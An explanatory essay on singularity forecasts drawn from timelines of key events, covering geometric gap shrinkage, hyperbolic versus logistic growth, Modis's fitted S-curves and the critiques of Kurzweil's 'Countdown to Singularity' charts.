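# Forecasting a Technological Singularity from Timelines of Key Events and Curves of Complexity

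## How a list of past events becomes a forecast

A technological singularity is a supposed future time when technology changes so fast or so deeply that human affairs as people now know them could not continue. Many arguments for such a time start from one technology, usually artificial intelligence, and consider what it might do. Others start from a list of the great turning points in the history of the cosmos, life and humankind. The gaps between these events shrink over time, and forecasters extend this trend to the date when the gaps would reach zero. Most of the resulting dates fall in the first half of the twenty-first century.

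The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it would have to end. He summarized the conversation without quotation marks and gave no date or formula. The remark already appears in the same form in the draft preserved with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Vinge (1993) repeated it in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the idea popular, and overviews of the field still open with it, including *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* by Panov, LePoire and colleagues.

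The next page of the memoir describes something closer to the method. Von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail, and Ulam thought this knowledge shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and imminent.

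In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov (2018) makes the modern argument that although different authors pick different key events, their curves of growing complexity or shrinking gaps are consistent with one another. His evidence is fifteen lists that the inventor Ray Kurzweil collected. Potapov draws two regularities from them. Systems with a given level of control (his measure of evolutionary stage, running from simple motion up to culture) grow exponentially, and the time before the next transition shrinks geometrically. The argument relies on agreement between lists as well as shrinkage within each one, because readers of a single list will suspect that its maker chose the events based on personal preference.

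### Four steps and an invented example

The recipe itself is short.

1. Choose the key events, meaning the turning points important enough to include.
2. Date them.
3. Measure the gaps, each gap being the time from one key event to the next.
4. Fit a rule to the gaps and extend it past the last event.

Choosing which events to include requires judgement from early on. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, one of the most careful attempts, concedes that "there is no exact method" for selecting them and offers his list as a hypothesis. Dating the events is less of a problem. Panov reckons that any date could move by up to 30 per cent of its distance from the present without harming the analysis, which is believable for a series that runs from billions of years down to decades.

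The last step requires a reason for preferring one rule to another. Potapov holds that, without further information, the simplest extrapolation is the most probable. But he acknowledges two simple candidates, a curve that runs to infinity and an S-shaped curve that levels off, so simplicity alone does not determine which to use.

An invented list shows what the recipe does. Suppose that key events fall in the years 0, 100, 150, 175 and 187.5. The gaps are 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years, so each is half the one before. The number by which each gap is divided to get the next is the shrinkage factor, written α, and here α = 2. If the rule goes on, the next gaps last 6.25 years, then 3.125, and so forth. Each new gap uses up exactly half of the time that remains before the year 200. The total therefore creeps towards 200 and never passes it:

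100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200

The limit date, written t*, is the year 200, and it follows from five dates and one assumption. Taken literally, these also imply that the tenth gap lasts about ten weeks, that the twentieth lasts less than two hours, and that infinitely many key events occur before the year 200.

### Three laws of growth

Writers in this field often call growth "exponential" when they mean something faster, and whether a forecast has a limit date depends on the difference. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1.

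| Year | Exponential: doubles every 50 years | Hyperbolic: 200/(200 − t) | Logistic: ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 190 | 13.9 | 20 | 12.3 |
| 199 | 15.8 | 200 | 13.7 |
| 200 | 16 | undefined | 13.9 |
| 400 | 256 | no meaning | 72 |
| 600 | 4,096 | no meaning | 98 |

In exponential growth, a quantity N grows at a rate proportional to its size, dN/dt = kN. Its doubling time is constant, and it is finite at every date.

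Logistic growth begins in almost the same way, but its relative growth rate falls as the quantity rises toward a ceiling, K: dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K). In the table, the logistic column stays within about 7 per cent of the exponential one for the first 150 years. It doesn't reach its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, until around year 331. An observer in year 100 with rough data could not tell which curve the quantity was following.

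In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate rises with size. The equation is dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant, and its solution is N = C/(t* − t). In the table, C and t* are both 200. The hyperbola lags behind the exponential until about year 185, then overtakes it. Its doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, which are the gaps in the invented list. In year 200 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call a point where a function is undefined in this way a singularity. After year 200 the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a count of events. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) applies all three equations to world population. In that paper, the equation for a curve that levels off differs from the equation for one that grows without bound as it nears a fixed date only in the sign of an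 N² term.

Growth that is faster than exponential does not always reach infinity at a finite date. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* infers such a limit date from superexponential growth in human history. That inference holds for the usual family of models, in which a quantity N grows at a speed proportional to N raised to a power r. An r of 1 gives an exponential, and any r above 1 gives a limit date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general condition. The time N takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that height, and a limit date exists only if these times, added up from the starting value to infinity, have a finite sum. When growth is proportional to N × log N, the sum is infinite, so N stays finite at every date even though it eventually outgrows every exponential. A forecaster who derives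 a limit date from history therefore has to show that growth accelerates enough to make this sum finite.

Ord also warns that a good fit over one period doesn't show how growth will continue. Exponential growth is often the early part of an S-curve, and a hyperbola can likewise describe the early part of a process that a limiting factor later slows.

### What each law looks like on a graph

On ordinary axes, all three curves start low and bend upwards, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. Changing the axes helps, because each curve becomes a straight or nearly straight line on a particular kind of plot.

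A semi-log plot shows time on an ordinary scale, while each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same number. An exponential becomes a straight line. A hyperbola still curves upwards, much as an exponential does on ordinary axes. A logistic curve is nearly straight at first, then levels off.

On a log-log plot, each equal step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. In this literature, the horizontal axis usually shows the time left before t*. A hyperbola is a straight line on this plot, because the quantity grows tenfold each time the time left shrinks to a tenth. An exponential is almost flat close to t* and falls more and more steeply further back. A logistic curve that has not yet reached its inflection point looks much the same as an exponential.

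To draw this log-log plot, you must first choose the limit date, t*. Smith and Moore, in *World Population Growth When Is Doomsday*, describe a classroom exercise in which students try different dates until the points lie as straight as possible. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, does the same but uses least squares, a standard measure of misfit, instead of judging by eye.

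Yakovenko thinks this procedure is good for finding the steepness of the curve but poor for finding t*. He cites earlier work on population by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried limit dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Shifting the date by twenty years moved the exponent only from 0.88 to 1.14, which is still close to 1, the value for a simple hyperbola. With lists of key events, the choice of date also depends almost entirely on the last few events, because an event ten million years ago sits at practically the same spot on the plot whether t* is 2030 or 2050.

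Yakovenko prefers to plot the inverse, 1/N, on ordinary axes. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that slopes down to zero at t*, with no need to guess the date in advance. For a list of key events, the matching plot is the gap between events against the date. Ordinary axes work well for a few centuries of population figures. On a list that spans billions of years, they would squeeze the whole human past into one corner, so people who compile such lists go back to logarithms.

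### One claim in two forms

Some authors say that the gaps between events shrink in a geometric series, and others say that the rate of change follows a hyperbola. A few lines of algebra show that the two descriptions are equivalent.

Panov writes the ideal series as

t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

Here n numbers the events from zero, t_n is the date of event n, T is the time from event zero to the limit date, and α is the shrinkage factor, which must be greater than 1. At event n, the time left is T/αⁿ. At the next event it is that amount divided by α. The gap between the two events is the difference:

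gap after event n = (1 − 1/α) × (t* − t_n)

So every gap is the same fraction of the time that remains. In the invented list the fraction is one half, so the gap is 100 years when 200 years are left and 25 years when 50 are left.

The event rate is one divided by the gap, that is, key events per year. Korotayev credits Panov with this step, which Kurzweil's charts of "time to next event" lacked. Turning the last equation upside down gives

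event rate = C/(t* − t), with C = α/(α − 1)

and this is the hyperbola again. For the invented list C = 2, and the rate at year 100 is 2/100, or one event in fifty years, as it should be. The reasoning also runs backwards. If the event rate is C/(t* − t) and C is greater than 1, each gap takes up the fraction 1/C of the time left, and the gaps must shrink by the constant factor α = C/(C − 1).

Korotayev illustrates the scale by rounding C to 2 in one of his own fits. Key events then come about once every billion years when two billion years remain before the limit date, once every thousand years when two thousand remain, and once every hundred years when two hundred remain.

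Panov's series also forms a straight line when the logarithm of the time left, t* − t_n, is plotted against the event number n. Taking logarithms gives log(t* − t_n) = log T − n log α, so the line has slope −log α, from which α can be calculated.

The time from the latest event to the limit date t* equals the latest gap divided by (α − 1). If the last two events are forty years apart, the limit date falls forty years after the last event when the gaps halve (α = 2), and twenty years after it when they shrink by a factor of three (α = 3). A list that ends in modern times with a short gap will therefore always give a limit date nearby, however many billions of years the list covers.

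The equivalence also clears up much of the confusion about whether the process is exponential. Korotayev quotes the historian Akop Nazaretyan, who described the same findings as a strictly decreasing geometric progression in one article and as a hyperbolic curve that turns vertical in another. Both descriptions are right. The gaps between events shrink exponentially with event number, but the event rate rises hyperbolically over calendar time, so it is wrong to call the process exponential.

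If the event rate rose exponentially, the gaps would shrink more slowly than in the invented list, for example 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, where the n-th gap is 100/n. Both lists start with gaps of 100 and 50, and in both the gaps shrink towards zero. But the sum of the 100/n gaps grows without bound, so that list has no limit date. A forecaster with only a few uncertain gaps is choosing between these two patterns, and that choice determines whether there is a date to forecast.

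The pattern may be real, or it may come from the way people remember and select events, which leaves many recent events on the list and few remote ones. Even if the pattern is real, the meaning of the limit date is unclear, because the rule behind it breaks down there. Korotayev and LePoire report in *The Singularity in Big History* that researchers who accept the trend still disagree about whether change near that date will speed up further, slow down, flatten out or collapse.

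## Modis's milestones and the fitted S-curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis (2002) listed key events from the Big Bang to the Internet. Kurzweil later reused the data in charts that point to a coming singularity. Modis, however, fitted an S-curve to the data and found that the rate of change had just peaked, so major events should now arrive further and further apart.

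### Twenty-eight events from thirteen lists

Modis began with 20 events that he and colleagues had picked in a brainstorming session. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had made and chose twelve, which he used alongside one of his own. The twelve include the Cosmic Calendar, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan scaled the history of the universe to a single year, and timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a list without dates, and Modis added the dates.

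The lists contain 302 dates in total. To merge the lists, Modis drew a histogram with time bins that widen logarithmically towards the past, and he set the bins so that each contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical milestone", which gave him 28 milestones. The table shows nine of them, with dates from *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), the posted version of a 2022 journal article.

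| No. | Event | Years before 2000 | Gap to next event (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion |
| 5 | First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| 15 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 |
| 21 | Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 |
| 25 | Industrial and political revolutions | 223 | 123 |
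| 26 | Modern physics, radio, electricity, automobile | 100 | 50 |
| 27 | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome sequenced | 5 | unknown |

Some dates look wrong because each one stands for a cluster of events. The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about ten million years too late, because it is grouped with the first primates.

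The bins are a bigger worry. Even if dates were scattered thickly across history with no pattern, taking one event per bin, from bins that widen by a constant factor going back in time, would yield gaps that shrink geometrically toward the present. Modis answers that he did not choose the bins arbitrarily, because the clusters were already obvious when he plotted the dates on a series of ordinary graphs. He may be right, but some of the regularity in the merged list could still come from the merging.

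The list is also weak at its recent end, where the dates of events 27 and 28 come from Modis alone. Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's reached into the twentieth century, and its last entry groups modern science, global culture and space travel under "now". Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap.

### From gaps to complexity

Modis wanted to know how much complexity each event had added to the world. He found no definition of complexity that would let him measure it directly, so he started from importance. An event matters more, he reasoned, if it adds more complexity, and also if the world then stays as the event left it for longer. He multiplied the two:

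importance = complexity added × time until the next event

He then assumed that all 28 events are equally important. Importance becomes a constant, and dividing by the gap gives

complexity added = constant / gap

The units are arbitrary, but Modis's published figures match a constant of 1 with gaps measured in years. The Renaissance came 316 years before the industrial revolution, so its complexity is 1/316, or 0.0032. The industrial revolution came 123 years before modern physics, so its complexity is 1/123, or 0.0081, about two and a half times as much. Event 27 has a complexity of 1/45, or 0.022. The Internet had no complexity value in 2002 because the next milestone, event 29, had not happened yet.

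With the constant set to 1, "complexity added" is the event rate. The calculation uses no measurement of how intricate anything is. The results measure how closely Modis's events are spaced in time, and they measure complexity only if the events are equally important, as assumed.

### Two curves and two futures

Modis plotted the 27 scores against event number because the recent events would have bunched into a nearly vertical line on a calendar axis. He then fitted two curves.

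Modis's exponential multiplies complexity by the same factor, 2.13, at each event. The shrinkage factor is therefore also 2.13. Plotted against calendar time, the curve is a hyperbola with a limit date. Korotayev fitted the hyperbola directly to the same list in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) and put the limit at 2029.

The other curve is a bell. If complexity accumulates along a logistic curve, the amount that each event adds rises at first, peaks at the inflection point and then falls. The formula for event n is

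complexity added = Mk / [(1 + e^(−k(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))]

where M is the total complexity that will ever accumulate, k is the steepness and n₀ is the position of the peak. The best fit had M = 0.1375, k = 0.7735 and n₀ = 27.89. Event 27.89 falls most of the way from 1950 to 1995, and Modis accordingly dated the peak to about 1990.

To forecast the next event, Modis read the height of the bell curve at that event's number and converted it back into a gap in years. The height is 0.0265 at n = 28, which puts that event 38 years after the Internet, and 0.0223 at n = 29, which puts the following event 45 years later. The dates below come from *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), which counts from 1995, the date of the last event, as the formula requires. In 2002 Modis had counted from 2000, so he gave the first three S-curve dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152.

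| Event | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

In 2002 Modis gave two reasons for keeping the S-curve. One was that the exponential defied common sense. Under it, all future gaps between milestones add up to less than 26 years, so people then in middle age would live to see "all the change that can ever take place". This is a fair objection to extrapolating the exponential to its limit, but it doesn't show when the milestones will stop following it.

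The other reason was that the S-curve fitted the data better. A chi-square test, which compares a curve's misfit with the errors in the data, gave the S-curve a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent. Each figure is the probability that errors of the assumed size would produce a misfit at least that large if the curve were right, not the probability that the curve is right. Neither figure is low enough to rule out its curve.

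Modis acknowledges that the two fits differ only at the last point. For the gap after event 27, the exponential gives 29 years and the S-curve gives 42, while the gap in the list is 45. If he had dated his latest event to 1979 instead of 1995, the exponential would have matched the last point. The dates at both ends of that gap came from only one list, so Modis could not estimate an error from the spread between lists, and he says that he assigned the average error "arbitrarily". In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously", and in 2012 he called the quality of the fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments".

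Modis's statistical work rests on his conviction that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. In 2002 he argued that complexity breeds more complexity but that too much of it cripples a system, and that these two effects together produce logistic growth. He later added an argument from physics, using an example by the physicist Sean Carroll. Cream resting on coffee and cream fully mixed into it are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complex. As the cream mixes, disorder keeps rising, while complexity rises and then falls. The comparison is loose, since a cup of coffee left alone is a closed system and Modis describes the evolving world as an open one.

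Even if all growth levels off, it could do so much later than Modis thinks. His 2006 essay gives a second estimate, based on the rule of thumb that a process that already looks explosive has less than a hundredfold growth left. By this estimate, the slowdown would not start until event 32, around 2020, when a world-changing event would occur every six months. Modis thought the two estimates agreed well, given how crude the methods were.

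### The forecast meets the calendar

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) updated his original article. The exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. He still expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the 2022 journal article, he raised the count of missing milestones to five.

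*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis 2023) named AI as event 29, and *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than Modis had forecast. He also limited the list to human history, which he thought more coherent and easier to defend. This left fourteen events, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI. The peak falls at event 13.75 when he uses all 128 milestones in his new data, and at 13.71 when he uses only the 56 that at least two entries mention. The fits put the next event of comparable weight at 2052 or 2050, and the one after that at 2092 or 2085.

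*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) reports a fit with 14 events, a peak near event 13.7, an R² of 0.980 and a next event around 2050. Every figure in the fit is the same as in the 2025 fit to the 56 major milestones, so the paper adds no new evidence for the curve.

The formula reproduces the 2050 date. With M = 0.1849, k = 0.8119 and n₀ = 13.71, the bell curve has a value of 0.037 at event 14. The reciprocal is 27 years, and adding that to 2023 gives 2050.

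By Modis's dating, the next milestone came 28 years after the Internet. The original S-curve forecast was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 13, so the S-curve came closer. Modis had also named AI in advance as a candidate for that milestone. This counts in his favour, though less than it would if someone else had chosen the milestone and its date.

The peak moved from around 1990 in the 2002 fit to around 2015 in the later one. The later date corresponds to event 13.71, about seven-tenths of the way from the Internet to AI. In both fits, the peak came shortly before the newest event on the list.

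### What the peak rests on

The scores of the 14-event list rise enormously over time. The gap between fire and language is 400,000 years, about 14,000 times the 28-year gap between the Internet and AI. A few misjudged events could not undo a rise that large. The peak is a much smaller feature and depends on the last three scores, which come from gaps of 46, 46 and 28 years. If the gaps had kept shrinking by the earlier factor of about 2.25, they would have been roughly 46, 20 and 9 years.

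Modis acknowledges that the data follow a plain exponential up to the Renaissance and that the six most recent events heavily influence the forecasts. He presents this reliance on recent events as a strength, since people are unlikely to have forgotten any of the most important events of the past five centuries. It also means that the data from the thousands of centuries before the Renaissance provide almost no support for the claim that change is about to slow.

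A high R² does not settle the matter either. A straight line through the logarithms of the same thirteen gaps, which assumes that each gap shrinks by a constant factor and that there is no peak, also has an R² of 0.98. The two R² values are on different scales, so they can't show which curve fits better, but the second alone would suggest that the exponential is an excellent fit. Extended past AI, the line puts the next event around 2028 and the limit date around 2033. It underestimates the last gap, giving 13 years where the list has 28. But it overestimates the gap between agriculture and writing by almost the same factor, and nobody treats that as evidence of a turning point. The 2002 paper reported an exponential fit for comparison, but the 2025 and 2026 papers do not.

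A lull at the end of the list would not be the first. Modis saw seven smaller S-curves inside the large one, among them geological evolution, the emergence of humans, civilization and science. In each, events crowd together and then settle into a steady rhythm. One steady stretch lasted almost 800 million years before acceleration resumed. He described the twentieth century as another such stretch and expected a decline to follow. The two equal gaps of 46 years would fit either a final peak or another pause.

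Oddly, the formula also makes an event's complexity depend on what happens after it. When Modis expected the next milestone in 2033, the Internet, dated to 1995, had a projected score of 1/38, or 0.026. Once he dated AI to 2023, the Internet's score became 1/28, or 0.036. AI has no score yet. The 2023 paper forecast that it would add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, and the 2025 paper forecasts slightly more. If a comparable event came in 2030, AI would score 1/7, or 0.14, nearly four times the peak of the published bell curve.

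The date chosen for AI therefore matters a great deal. Modis dates an event from when society began to feel its impact significantly, and 2023 is a reasonable choice by that rule. Someone else might choose 2016, when a program beat one of the world's best Go players, or count two events, the first in 2012, when deep neural networks won a major image-recognition contest.

A rough calculation of the effect keeps the steepness k at 0.81, because the long rise before the Renaissance largely determines k, and uses only the last two scores to set the position and height of the bell.

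| Date given to AI | Last two scores | Peak at event | Next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 0.022, 0.026 | 13.1 | 2076 |
| 2023 | 0.022, 0.036 | 14.3 | 2045 |
| 2016 | 0.022, 0.048 | 17.5 | 2026 |
| 2012 and 2023, as two events | 0.059, 0.091 | 15.0 | 2032 |

A single AI event in 2012 would give no peak, because the last step would be steeper than the exponential. Modis's fit uses all thirteen scores and would probably shift less. Still, the predicted date of the next event can fall anywhere from 2026 to 2076, depending on how one entry in the same history is treated.

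Merging events has the opposite effect. A historian might treat the Internet and AI as one digital revolution centred on 2009. The gap after the nuclear age would then be 60 years, and the nuclear age's score would drop to 0.017. That is below the score for modern physics, so the peak would already lie in the twentieth century. Modis often merges events himself. Event 12 in his new list combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor, Sputnik and the Second World War.

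Using event number as the horizontal axis creates another problem. A logistic curve is symmetrical about its peak, so the gaps between events after the peak must mirror the gaps before it, all the way back to the first event. From the original list, Modis therefore inferred that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years, which he thought did not really conflict with the roughly five billion years left to the solar system. But the symmetry comes from the chosen formula, and no data from beyond the peak support it.

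A shorter list can also put the peak in a different century. In 2002 Modis applied his method to 13 evolutionary transitions compiled by Richard Coren and obtained a peak around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how coarse Coren's list is, and added that agreement so close had to be partly luck. The 130-year difference is negligible on a scale of billions of years, but it is decisive for judging whether change is slowing now.

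### His defence of equal importance and of his experts

Modis has always conceded that the milestones are only approximately equal in importance. In 2002 he argued that a list of only the greatest events has a high average importance and a comparatively small spread around it. He considers the events broadly comparable because each was "transformative enough to reshape subsequent human development".

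Milestones that all pass a high bar can still differ widely in importance, just as the richest people on a list of billionaires own hundreds of times as much as the poorest. The assumption of equal importance can tolerate a fair amount of error where the scores differ by factors of thousands. At the peak, however, they differ by less than a factor of two, so the shape of the top of the curve would change if the Internet mattered twice as much as the transistor and its companions, or half as much. Modis also wrote in the 2002 paper that when several events share a date, the importance of the milestone is the sum of theirs. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, because his crowded twentieth-century clusters should then outweigh an entry such as the earliest burial of the dead.

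Modis answers the charge of personal bias by pointing to the people he consulted. For the 2025 paper, he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. The data combine Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list Modis wrote with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT produced and Modis checked and edited. After seeing his list, the laureates John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. He takes their silence about the rest as tacit approval.

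This is better than a list drawn up by one man, and it probably helps with the older events, but it helps less with the recent ones. Sagan's and Boyer's lists, as Modis printed them in 2002, include neither the Internet nor AI. Those events must have come from Modis and Schwartz, from ChatGPT or from the late additions, and the scientists who made the additions could see Modis's selection when they made them.

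Modis also points out that all 128 milestones and the 56 major ones lead to nearly the same forecast. He explains that the major milestones appear several times in the full set and dominate its clusters, so the two fits largely share their data. As outside support, he notes that world population growth peaked in 1997 by his own fit, about 25 years ahead of the complexity curve, which is roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He grants that this does not prove a causal link.

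## Kurzweil's chart of fifteen lists

Kurzweil introduced most readers to the lists that Modis collected, but drew the opposite conclusion from them. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots key events in four charts. Three of them use the same logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next one on the list.

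The first chart shows about twenty events that Kurzweil chose himself, from the origin of life to the personal computer. They fall close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. A second chart plots the same data with time on a linear scale, where nearly all the events cluster at the present.

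The book's website has a page, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, with references for the dates in these two charts. It cites fossil studies, an encyclopedia of science and the Computer History Museum's timeline. These are respectable sources for when the first reptiles lived or when people began to write, but they don't explain why the list includes reptiles and city-states and leaves out flowering plants and money.

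Kurzweil anticipated that complaint and wrote that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". On the third chart he overlaid fifteen lists. The line becomes a thick band because the lists differ in their dates and in what they include, but it runs in the same direction. The fourth chart plots Modis's 28 merged milestones.

### The charge of stacking the deck

The complaint was several years old by then. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had watched Kurzweil show slide after slide of accelerating history, labelled a "countdown" to the singularity, at an event in Atlanta where Lanier spoke after him. In *Postscript Re* (2000), Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find". The better-known phrase "connect-the-dots" comes from the summary that Kurzweil's website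 added when it republished the essay in 2001.

Lanier showed that the same trick can easily produce other trends. A pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Someone in the 1960s could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement and the movements that followed it. The gaps between those events also shrink, and Lanier, who was nine in 1969, remembered people feeling that some great change was due around then. He also objected that Kurzweil put the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most animal body plans) on the same curve as modern gadgets, as if they were the same kind of thing.

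Kurzweil's *One Half of an Argument* (2001) replied to Lanier that the trends become clearer as more points are added. Kurzweil argued this from computers, asking whether Lanier imagined that some calculating device of 1901 gave more computing for the money than one of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can look up the price and speed of a machine that Kurzweil left out and check whether it falls on the curve. But a missing milestone has no measured value to check, and adding it changes the gap on either side.

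In a February 2005 talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, Kurzweil said he had taken fifteen lists from "key thinkers" because an unnamed observer had said that he "just put points on this graph". These people, he said, "were not trying to make my point". Kurzweil (2007) repeated the story with fourteen lists from fourteen thinkers. He added that nobody thinks the Internet took a million years to evolve or that the Cambrian explosion happened in ten years. That is true, but it concerns how long each development lasted, while the chart plots the time between one listed event and the next.

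### Fifteen lists, one collector

The key to the third chart lists the twelve outside sources of Modis's 2002 paper, along with Richard Coren, "Modis 2002" and "Modis 2003". The 2002 paper has 302 dates, and Coren has 13. "Modis 2003" may add another 28 if it matches the merged list from 2002, which would bring the chart to roughly 340 points.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis explained that he had researched fourteen of these lists himself and had tried to find independent ones, but "did not succeed very well". He considered two of them "heavily biased" by the other twelve. One was his own 2002 list, which consisted of guesses, and the other was Boyer's, for which he had supplied the dates. At least one of the other twelve had a weak source, an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The fifteenth list, "Modis 2003", was the average of thirteen of the other fourteen,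 so it was almost certain to agree with them. Kurzweil's fourth chart then presents the same kind of average as further confirmation.

Excluding the average, the guesses and Boyer's borrowed dates leaves twelve lists. All but Sagan's come from specialists who each covered part of the past, so the band on the chart is made of overlapping pieces, and its twentieth-century end relies heavily on Modis's own entries.

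Modis overstated his case in two places. He wrote that all the data in Kurzweil's first chapter came from his own articles, but Kurzweil's selection had separate references. He also accused Kurzweil of boasting of fifteen "independent" sources, when Kurzweil had written "different" in the book. Kurzweil's claim in his talk that these were "just lists in reference works" is harder to defend, because it is true of the Britannica but not of a list that Modis drew up for a study of accelerating change. Neither man checked the quality of the dates in any depth, though Modis acknowledged this.

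### Carrying the line to the present

Kurzweil's chart stops at the personal computer, in the 1970s. Kevin Drum's *The Singularity*, a September 2005 post for the Washington Monthly, extended the line to August 2005. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that machines would become truly intelligent, and he accepted the trends in computing. But his longer line implied that inventions as important as agriculture or the computer should by then be arriving about a week apart. On that trend, he wrote, the singularity "should be right on our doorstep" and "not 40 years away".

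The two ends of the chart explain his result. By Kurzweil's references, life began some 3.7 billion years ago, and the gap before the next event was two billion years, about half the time from then to the present. The personal computer came almost thirty years before the book, and the gap after it was fourteen years, also about half the time left. A straight line between these points means that every gap is half of the time left, as in the invented list with a shrinkage factor of 2. Here the time left runs out at the present because the horizontal axis counts back from the present. By this rule, after the Web of about 1990, the next key event would come around 1998, the one after that around 2001, and infinitely many before the end of 2005.

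The writer Kevin Kelly generalized the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his site The Technium. Any graph of this type, he argued, "will show a singularity at Time 0, that is, now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but someone else could have drawn it.)

Modis's dates can be used to test this. The gap between the invention of writing and the next event is 50 per cent of the time from writing to 2000, and the equivalent figure for the Renaissance is 59 per cent. If the end date is 1800 instead, the figures are 52 and 93 per cent. The Renaissance point would therefore have been too high for a straight line, a sign that the true limit was later than 1800. So Kelly is strictly wrong, because a series that converges on one date gives a straight line only when the axis counts back from that date. But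 changing the end date from 1800 to 2000 moves the Renaissance by only a fifth of the distance between successive powers of ten, on an axis that covers about ten of them. Nobody would notice that by eye, especially in a band thickened by fifteen lists. A chart-maker in 1800 would also have added recent events that later authors left out, which would have straightened the line again.

The chart would also change little if its axis counted back from 2045 instead of 2005. Even the personal computer would move by only about two-fifths of a power of ten, so the chart provides little reason to choose either date.

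Kelly made a second argument, about ordinary exponential growth. On linear axes, an exponential curve looks vertical near its latest point, wherever that point is. He reproduced drawings by Philip Winston that extend the same curve by ten years, then by another ten, and each time the stretch that had looked vertical becomes part of the flat section. The argument is correct, and it shows that an exponential curve has no special date. But it does not apply to a hyperbola, which Korotayev points out is what the chart shows, although both Kelly and Kurzweil called the line exponential.

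### What Kurzweil conceded

Kurzweil gave both critics almost the same answer. He emailed Drum that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot" and that such a plot is meant only to show that a phenomenon accelerated in the past. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid". He said a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then must check that the growth will not reach a limit. He added that his singularity was like the event horizon of a black hole and did not involve infinity.

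This is too strict as a general rule about log-log plots. Scientists routinely extend power laws on such axes, and Korotayev used such a fit to get a limit date of 2029 for Modis's list. Kurzweil gave a better reason in the email to Drum, that the time axis on this chart cannot go into the future because it ends at the present. Forecasting from the chart therefore requires choosing a limit date first.

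By Kurzweil's own account, the chart no longer works as a forecast. It still describes the past, showing that the gaps between key events get shorter in lists that were mostly gathered by Modis. Kurzweil titled his first chart "Countdown to Singularity", which implies much more than that.

Kurzweil pointed to a chart later in the book whose line he thought could be extended. It shows how quickly people adopted new means of communication. The telephone took about half a century to come into wide use, television and radio took decades, and mobile phones took about eight years. Adoption time is a different quantity from the gap between key events. The chart also covers little more than a century, so the fifteen lists, which span billions of years, are not evidence for its trend.

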